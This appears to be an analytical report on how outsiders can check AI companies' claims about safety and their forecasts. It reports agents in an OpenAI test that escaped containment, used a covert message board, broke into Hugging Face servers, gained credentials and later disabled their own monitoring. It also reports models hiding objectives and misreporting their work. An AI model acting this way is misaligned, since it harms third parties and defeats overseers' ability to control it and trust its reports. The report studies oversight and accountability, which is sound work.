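| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
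| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The experts also found that almost no company let genuinely independent reviewers check its safety tests. None had put the flagship models in the index through a human uplift trial, which measures how much AI helps people cause harm.

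The institute acknowledges it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A company that describes safeguards it doesn't have could therefore earn a better grade than one that admits to a gap. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, slightly ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. About a week before that date, a team inside OpenAI noticed a model reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. OpenAI did not publish this until August, so the experts could not have taken it into account.

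Some of the index's indicators have little to do with accuracy, such as whether a company endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The index is more useful for comparing companies' promises and tracking how they change between editions.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights from theft, but a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero. Scores based on disclosures can also be too high for companies that exaggerate.

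### Promises that companies bent or rewrote

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for specific promises that AI companies have broken or changed. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes cases involving OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company rated High for hacking ability. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Fortune (2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53, which began making such frameworks binding in January 2026.

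OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. But it said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Under OpenAI's reading, therefore, nobody could reliably tell whether the safeguards were required. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

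The watchdog needed only public documents to find this problem, but nobody had the authority to decide which reading was right before the launch. California's attorney general can take such a dispute to court under SB 53, though customers would probably be using the model long before a judge ruled.

xAI's promise was much clearer. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding, though Gallagher replies that an agent acting by itself may be more dangerous than a chatbot if it lies. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

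Google had promised to run new safety tests whenever an update made a model materially more capable. In February 2026 it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. The evidence is circumstantial, but an auditor with access to Google's deployment records could quickly check which model Deep Think was using.

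Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher considers much thinner than its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it removed from the main framework its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. An auditor would have found no false statement, since Anthropic announced the change, but customers could no longer rely on the commitment.

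The watchdog's record lists suspected failures, so it does not show how many promises companies kept. Of these cases, only Google's may involve a false statement about present facts. The others concern what a promise meant, whether the company followed it, and how easily the company could withdraw it.

### What OpenAI said about containment and monitoring

The best-documented gap between what a company said and what happened concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. Beforehand, in December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* described layers of protection that included "egress controls, and monitoring". Egress controls limit what can leave a network. However, the passage is in a section on stopping people from misusing OpenAI's models, so it is not clear that it also covered OpenAI's own tests.

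Another post, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, described how OpenAI used one of its models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor coding agents inside the company. OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen "evidence of motivations beyond the original task", such as self-preservation. One reader asked how far anyone could trust the latest AI to report on itself. The post was about coding agents, however, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run its monitors of models' reasoning on the hacking tests that led to the break-in. Even if the post was accurate, it could have given readers too much confidence in OpenAI's monitoring as a whole.

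In July 2026, hundreds of agents were taking a hacking test in an OpenAI environment that was supposed to be closed. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

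OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios provide most of the timeline:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission, and saw one using an improvised message board.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board. They decided not to stop the test.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. It removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or its significance.
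- **10–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **19–21 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity. The company connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement the day after that.

OpenAI admitted that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had deliberately run the test without its usual protections to measure the most its models could do. This is a legitimate way to test, but safety then depends on the closed environment and on somebody watching it. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The company's statements about those products could therefore be true while its tests were much less safe.

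### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account, on 21 July, that it ran its tests in "a highly isolated environment". It disclosed in the same post that the models had got out, but did not mention that staff had seen agents on the internet almost two months earlier. Anyone reading only this post could have concluded that the escape came without warning.

Some details of OpenAI's account changed within a week. OpenAI first attributed the attack on Hugging Face to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that the second model was on its way to customers. On 28 July it said that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack. The August technical report describes a model from the same family as the forthcoming Astra creating an administrator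 credential for itself inside OpenAI's own systems, but this was a different break-in, so the report does not contradict the July statement.

OpenAI qualified some of its early statements with phrases such as "based on our review to date". A company investigating an attack should not have to wait for certainty before it says anything, but its early statements need to carry a date. A customer who quoted the July account in September would have repeated claims that OpenAI had since extended or corrected.

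OpenAI asked the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted. Their analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's report to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

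But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which included the attack on Hugging Face but not the sighting in May, the alert on 27 June or the discovery on 19 July. Redwood Research adds that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their remit. Their work is good evidence of how the agents behaved but provides little support for OpenAI's account of what managers knew and when. Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company's own report also does not explain employees' reasoning, such as why they let the test continue after the June alert.

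Tests shortly before release could not have caught this, as Apollo Research has argued, and European regulators might not have heard about it either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the damage. An embedded evaluator with access to security alerts would have had a better chance, since the break-in came about six weeks after the first signs. The evaluator would also have needed to talk to several teams, because the people handling the July incident did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

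### What California alleges and what OpenAI admits

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its Foundation. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers the community at large. The nuisance claim does not depend on deception, so California could win on it even if the court found every safety statement accurate.

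Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. The state's best way to prove deception would be to find a promise that clearly covered internal tests. If a promise covered only commercial products or one group of coding agents, OpenAI could argue that it had said nothing false.

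According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages do not define a loss of control, so the cases might range from a brief, harmless visit to a website to something like the Hugging Face attack. Those pages also omit the total number of tests. Eighty cases would be 0.8% of 10,000 tests but only 0.0008% of 10 million.

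Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that his office had served the company with an investigative subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's conclusion that "far more is required". The court can test the obstruction allegation fairly easily by comparing what Bonta requested with what OpenAI sent.

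| Subject | What OpenAI has said publicly | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Staff saw unauthorised internet access in May and let a test continue after an alert in June | OpenAI pressed ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak |
| Safeguards during tests | It switched some off to measure the models' full ability | It misled the public about how well it controlled and watched its tests |
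| Discovery of the attack | Its own security team found the activity | By OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control after Hugging Face told it about the attack |
| Number of incidents | Its reply to the lawsuit, as quoted in news reports, gives no total | OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control |
| Cooperation | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general | It thwarted the investigation |

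The disagreement over who discovered the attack matters because OpenAI's monitoring would look better if it had caught the agents itself. OpenAI dates its alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, and says it then notified Hugging Face. The alert log and the first messages between the two companies should show which one told the other.

California wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state wants compensation for people and organisations that suffered losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

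OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It noted that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. These steps count in its favour, but they mostly came after the attack and do not address the allegation that its earlier assurances were misleading. The independent report cannot resolve that allegation either, because OpenAI had not asked the investigators to check its account.

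The new safeguards need checking too. In August, OpenAI said it required its strictest security for work involving Astra or hacking models, and that many projects would stay paused until they met the new standard. According to Boone, the company disclosed in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders cannot tell whether those agents had bypassed the new controls or were working somewhere the controls did not yet apply.

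### Anthropic's sincere mistake

Anthropic's mistake about its hacking tests was simpler than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their environment, while Anthropic's models had an open internet connection that nobody had noticed. An outside auditor could have found the connection by trying to open a website from the test environment.

The firm that supplied the test environment had not noticed the connection either. A supplier wants to deliver a working product and has no particular reason to look for flaws in it, so its assurance cannot replace an independent check.

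Anthropic deserves credit for examining its old records and publishing what it found. According to Axios, its disclosure and a similar one by Meta came in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted other companies to look. The models' break-ins had already happened by then, so without the announcement they might have stayed hidden longer.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's November lawsuit against five AI developers, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites news reports that Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. These reports do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's July disclosure, which covered only its hacking tests. But they suggest that a review of one kind of test is a poor reason to believe a company has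 found all its incidents.

### What insiders can and cannot prove

Employees can know about problems that never appear in a company's documents. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had concluded that a model was dangerous enough, the policy would have required it to slow down while its rivals continued.

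Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, so his account is not evidence that any particular statement was false. He was also explaining why the company had dropped its binding commitments, and the pressure helps to justify that choice. But he is describing a weakness in his own employer's rules, which makes him more believable than a rival or campaigner. His account suggests that auditors should look hardest at models that a company placed just below one of its thresholds.

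David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism is worth investigating because, in his job, he would have seen how drafts changed before publication. But a broken culture would not necessarily make the reports inaccurate. Investigators would learn more from reading the drafts and asking Robinson which sentences changed, who changed them and why.

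California also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Their warning is about the future, so it does not help establish whether OpenAI described its past tests accurately, but it does show that some people who know the company well think the danger is serious.

The absence of complaints is even harder to interpret, because employees who expect retaliation may keep quiet about a false statement, and those who own shares have a financial reason to do the same. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies. Its reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies, and criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

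### Does disclosure make candid companies look worse?

OpenAI's objection that California singled it out has some merit. Bonta uses the company's own disclosures against it, including its October report about agents disabling their monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's experts did something similar. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to use by its own staff, and it disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier.

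Counting only publicly known incidents can make a less safe company look safer. Suppose a careful company has 20 incidents, detects most of them and reports 16. A careless company has 100, detects 10 and reports two. The public would think the careless company had one-eighth as many incidents as the careful one, when it actually had five times as many.

Companies can also suffer for disclosing too little. The four companies in the index without a published safety framework received a D- or an F in that area. A company that hides an incident also risks being exposed by the victim, and Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. Cruise's case suggests that a court may punish a company more harshly for concealing an accident than for the accident itself. Much of California's complaint likewise concerns information that OpenAI allegedly withheld. OpenAI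 may therefore be suffering both because it disclosed a lot and because it still did not disclose enough.

Companies could allow fairer comparisons by publishing how thoroughly they searched for incidents. Anthropic disclosed how many test runs it had reviewed, so readers at least know the size of its search. For the 80 cases at OpenAI, readers would need the number of tests, the definition of a loss of control and the share of the records that somebody had examined. A regulator could require the same information from every developer, so that even a company reporting no incidents would have to say whether it had looked for any.

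## Can claims about future AI be tested?

Nobody can show that a forecast is false before its deadline, and even afterwards, a forecast that something "could" or "may" happen is consistent with almost any outcome. For example, a year without a takeover would not disprove Paul Christiano's warning that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months.

Outsiders can check whether a company has bought what its forecast about AI would require, and they can eventually compare the forecast with what happened. US securities law deals with whether the speaker believed the forecast and had grounds for it, but the law is lenient toward the speaker.

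### The safe harbour for forecasts

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour from investor lawsuits for forward-looking statements, including revenue projections and management's plans for future products. Without it, companies might stop publishing forecasts because investors could sue over every one that failed. A company qualifies if it identifies the statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could make it wrong. If the warnings are inadequate, investors still have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Several appeals courts treat these as separate protections, so adequate warnings can shield a company even if its chief executive never believed the forecast.

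Much then depends on which warnings count as meaningful. In 2015 a federal appeals court let investors sue Harman, a maker of car electronics, over optimistic statements about its navigation devices. Harman had warned that its products might become obsolete, but the investors alleged that unsold devices were already piling up. A company can't satisfy the law by describing an existing problem as only a possibility.

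Suppose an AI company forecasts that its agents will work unsupervised by 2028. A good warning would disclose a specific problem, such as "Our agents disabled their own monitoring in tests this autumn, and we have not fixed the cause," rather than say that "technology is unpredictable." It would also tell the public something useful.

The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits under securities law, so the SEC can still bring a case. It also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, which excludes OpenAI. Anthropic can now use the safe harbour, except for statements connected with its initial public offering.

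### What protects a company in its first share sale

Congress excluded initial public offerings because buyers can't judge a newcomer's promises against a history of public reports. Section 11 of the Securities Act also makes a company liable for an important false statement in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, even if the mistake was innocent. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives the banks a financial reason to question the company's claims. Anthropic's offering had 22 such banks, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

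The SEC's involvement does not mean it has verified the claims in Anthropic's prospectus. The cover states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

A company still has some protection in a first offering. Under the "bespeaks caution" rule, which courts developed, specific warnings can make an optimistic forecast harmless. In 1993 an appeals court used it to dismiss a suit over bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus accompanied its forecast of repayment with detailed reasons why the debt might not be repaid. An SEC rule also protects forecasts made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an opinion in a prospectus is not false merely because it turns out wrong. But it can be misleading if the company did not hold it, or left out facts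 about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know.

Investors must also have a loss, and section 11 counts only the part below the offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). If someone who bought at the opening price sued when the shares were at $70, they could recover at most $13 a share, although they would have lost $41.50. While the price stays above $83, Anthropic would owe no damages under this section for a false safety statement in the prospectus.

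### What Anthropic told investors about danger

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus contains about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Some of the warnings are unusual for any company, though the length itself proves little, since a long list can make the serious items harder to find.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company adds that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It calls its safeguards "incomplete" and says that people have got around them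 before and may do so again. A court applying the Harman test would probably approve of that wording, because Anthropic admits what has already happened.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to detect misalignment. According to *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), the company also warns that a flaw in today's models could pass into their successors and compound, and that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred".

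Anthropic was more definite a week later, in an amendment filed on 2 November. It wrote that "we may imminently meet" the threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Three days afterwards, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The amendment is still a forecast, but it refers to an event that Anthropic has defined, so an evaluator could later check whether the event occurred.

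The warning about measurement is most directly relevant to other safety claims. Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and the company says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In June it had told customers that Claude Sonnet 5 posed "very low alignment risk". The two statements are compatible, but the warning is a reason to trust similar ratings less as models improve, and a customer who reads only a future model's system card might not know about it.

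### Does the prospectus play the danger down?

Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes. The filing's catastrophe passage gives no number, only a "could" that would be just as accurate if the chance were one in a million. It also attributes the worry to unnamed people inside and outside the company, though one of them is Amodei, the chief executive who signed the filing. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" because it wants to look like a normal company. In the video for prospective investors, Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles" if "we do this right", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He added that the company had to manage the risks carefully.

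The company could have an innocent reason for leaving out Amodei's estimate, because it is a personal judgement about the whole industry and lawyers would struggle to show a reasonable basis for it. But a prospectus can include an opinion if it is labelled as one, and investors might want to know that the company's chief executive thinks extinction is a serious possibility.

Other critics are less concerned with the tone of the warnings than with their consequences, because disclosing a risk doesn't commit a company to reducing it. Anthropic can warn that its models' abilities may outrun its safety measures, sell the shares and change nothing, with better protection against lawsuits than if it had said nothing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the filing counts harm to the public only where it could become a cost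 to Anthropic. For example, it never mentions people losing skills through reliance on AI. He wants the company to publish a separate statement of the risks to everyone else.

The warnings could have legal consequences. Anthropic tells investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If a flaw passes unnoticed from one Claude model to the next, the company can hardly say that it never considered the possibility. The sentence about the acceleration threshold matters more, because California requires Anthropic to follow its published safety framework. If the company meets the threshold, it will have to do what the framework then requires.

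However, the filing was a poor guide to what the company would do. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but about a month later Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks without waiting for its rivals.

### What OpenAI's delay keeps from the public

The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported on 13 September that OpenAI will not go public in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects an offering in 2027. OpenAI had already sent the SEC a confidential draft, which the public cannot read.

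In early September, for example, Anthropic's own announcements showed computing commitments of just over $180 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and no public document contained audited profit margins. Two months later, the amended prospectus put the commitments at almost five times that figure. Anthropic had signed some of the deals in between, but outsiders had clearly lacked a lot of information in September.

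OpenAI's spending plans are at least as hard to establish. In November 2025 Sam Altman said the company had about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030. Both figures could be accurate, since they cover different periods and the first may include options that OpenAI never has to use. A prospectus would separate binding contracts from spending that OpenAI only hopes to do. It would also have to state the risks and describe significant dealings between OpenAI and companies in which its executives own stakes. Directors and banks could be liable for its contents.

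Staying private may benefit safety, since OpenAI avoids the pressure of quarterly results while it deals with its containment problems. But it also means the public has to rely on blog posts and interviews for longer.

### From a pledge to a working data centre

A company that promises much larger AI systems needs money, chips and electricity, all of which outsiders can measure. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft announced that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud and contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

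The contract is the first thing to check. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, Anthropic had to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion through June 2033. That averages about $6.7 billion a year.

OpenAI's 2025 deal with Oracle offers a way to estimate how much power that money buys. The deal was reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt each year. At that price, Anthropic's minimum would pay for about half a gigawatt. If Azure charged $10 billion per gigawatt each year, the minimum would pay for two-thirds of a gigawatt. Anthropic would therefore probably have to buy more than the minimum to reach one gigawatt.

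Half a gigawatt would power about 200,000 to 250,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, based on Nvidia's estimate that 10 gigawatts would power four to five million. Running at full load all year, they would use about 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours, as much as some 400,000 American homes. The local utility would know about a power connection of that size.

Delivery comes last. The contract's payment period began only in November 2026, a year after the announcement, so anyone who had counted a gigawatt from the day of the pledge would have been at least a year early. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in late October that some chips it rents from others were arriving late.

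Suppliers' filings can help outsiders track whether planned computing capacity is delivered. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites the accounts of TeraWulf, a data-centre company, which show a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site, with delivery due across 2027 and 2028. Outsiders can use the location and dates to check whether construction is on schedule.

### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

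News reports have given at least six totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. The company left the overall figure blank in its October filing, so reporters and analysts produced their own.

| Reported total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Just over $180 billion | Anthropic's own announcements before the filing |
| $417 billion | Future computing and infrastructure leases in the October filing |
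| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus an estimated $125–150 billion of later capacity |
| $750–800 billion | Outside estimates made while the filing's total was blank |
| $895.4 billion | All signed purchase commitments and leases, in the 2 November amendment |
| $900.9 billion | The same obligations, updated on 10 November |

The $417 billion is a subtotal, which *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes as leases. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are $276.2 billion. If the leases and these commitments don't overlap, they add up to $693 billion, and other purchases and newly signed deals would account for the remaining $200 billion or so.

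Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reached the $542–567 billion range by adding extra capacity for 2028 to 2031 that is not in the filing's table of obligations. The range therefore appears to include an estimate that Anthropic left out of the table and to omit the cloud minimums that Anthropic must pay.

The best figure for signed obligations is $900.9 billion. Adding the later capacity would raise it to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion. But the total is spread over almost two decades: EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

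Those dates make the company's expectations testable. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue stayed at the third quarter's $16.96 billion, it would total about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Adding the $131.9 billion it held in cash and short-term investments gives $420 billion, about $31 billion less than the computing bill alone. The record $81.3 billion share sale, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), would cover that shortfall, but probably not four years of salaries and other costs as well. Anthropic is in effect betting that its revenue will grow substantially, while its customers are free to leave, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

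A financial commitment is better evidence than an interview that a company believes its claims about future AI, but how much better depends on the exit terms. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes a May 2026 contract with SpaceX worth up to $45 billion, at $1.25 billion a month. Either side could end it with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment was closer to $4 billion.

### What a count of chips cannot show

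Resources limit the size of a training run. Suppose a company has 225,000 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. In 90 days they could perform roughly 1.7 × 10²⁷ calculations, about 17 times California's threshold for a frontier model. If the company promised a run of 10²⁹ calculations that quarter, an outsider could be confident that this cluster was too small.

The same count is a much weaker guide to what the model will be able to do. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years of better methods would have the same effect as using eight times as many chips. Their plausible range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which puts the two-year gain between about three and 28 times. A forecast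 of capability based on hardware alone could therefore be badly wrong even if every data centre opened on schedule.

Companies also divide their chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. A new data centre may mean that a much stronger model is coming, or that more people are using the current one. Chip counts can disprove a claim about scale if they are too low, but they can't confirm a claim about intelligence.

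### How company forecasts have turned out

The remaining way to test a forecast is to wait and see whether it comes true. The four forecasts below show that AI companies have erred in both directions, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how accurate the companies are in general.

| Forecast | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | March 2025 | Missed for the industry as a whole |
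| New OpenAI models could reach High hacking ability | December 2025 | Right within two months |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue will reach $20–26 billion by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | Far too cautious |
| OpenAI will have an AI research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | Depends on the definition |

Amodei made the forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations. After the deadline passed, he said it had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that even the claim about Anthropic was misleading. In its prospectus, where mistakes carry liability, Anthropic says only that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code.

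OpenAI's warning about hacking came true quickly. The company rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra Critical that September. But the warning was hard to prove wrong because it said only what "could" happen, and OpenAI was rating its own models on its own scale.

Reuters reported the revenue projection, citing people familiar with Anthropic's plans. By May 2026 the company claimed revenue of $47 billion a year, nearly double the projection's optimistic case. Anyone who had dismissed the original range as hype and expected less would have been further off than the projection was.

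The research intern is the hardest to score. Altman described it as an internal goal, said OpenAI might "totally fail", and said it would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, a detail an outsider could check. By September 2026 leading models could finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and in mathematics they had gone well beyond what anyone expects of an intern, so by that standard OpenAI met the goal. But a manager might also expect an intern to follow one project for months and report failures honestly, and OpenAI cancelled a model that month partly because the model misreported its work. Because no test was agreed in advance, it is reasonable to conclude either that OpenAI met the goal or that it missed it.

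Forecasts with probabilities are easier to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In 2022 Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Christiano scored 0.85 and Yudkowsky at most 0.71.

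One result cannot prove an 8% forecast wrong, because events with an 8% chance happen about one time in 12. But if a forecaster gave 8% to each of 50 unrelated events and 12 of them happened, that would be strong evidence of bad judgement. If the forecasts were accurate, 12 or more events would happen in fewer than one in a thousand such sets of 50.

The Brier score also rewards honesty, because people who overstate or understate a probability should expect a higher, and therefore worse, score over time. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 25% chance that the company's agents will cause a serious break-in next year. Saying 25% gives an expected score of 0.19. Saying 5% to calm customers raises it to 0.23, and saying 60% to impress lawmakers raises it to 0.31.

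This doesn't help with Amodei's 10–25% estimate of the end of humanity, because the estimate has no deadline and nobody would be left to score it if it came true. Companies could instead forecast smaller, related outcomes, such as how many times their agents will escape a test environment in the coming year. They would need to publish the probability, the deadline and the definition of the outcome beforehand, and let someone outside the company judge the result.

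## Are regulators' penalties and resources large enough to deter false claims?

A company can expect regulators to catch a false claim and still profit from making it, provided the fine is small enough. The economist Gary Becker worked out the general rule in 1968. For a company that cares only about money, a false claim pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

Here *G* is what the company gains from the claim, *p* is the chance that an enforcer proves it false, and *F* is the penalty. Lawmakers can raise *F* by changing a number in a statute, but raising *p* takes investigators, evidence and time.

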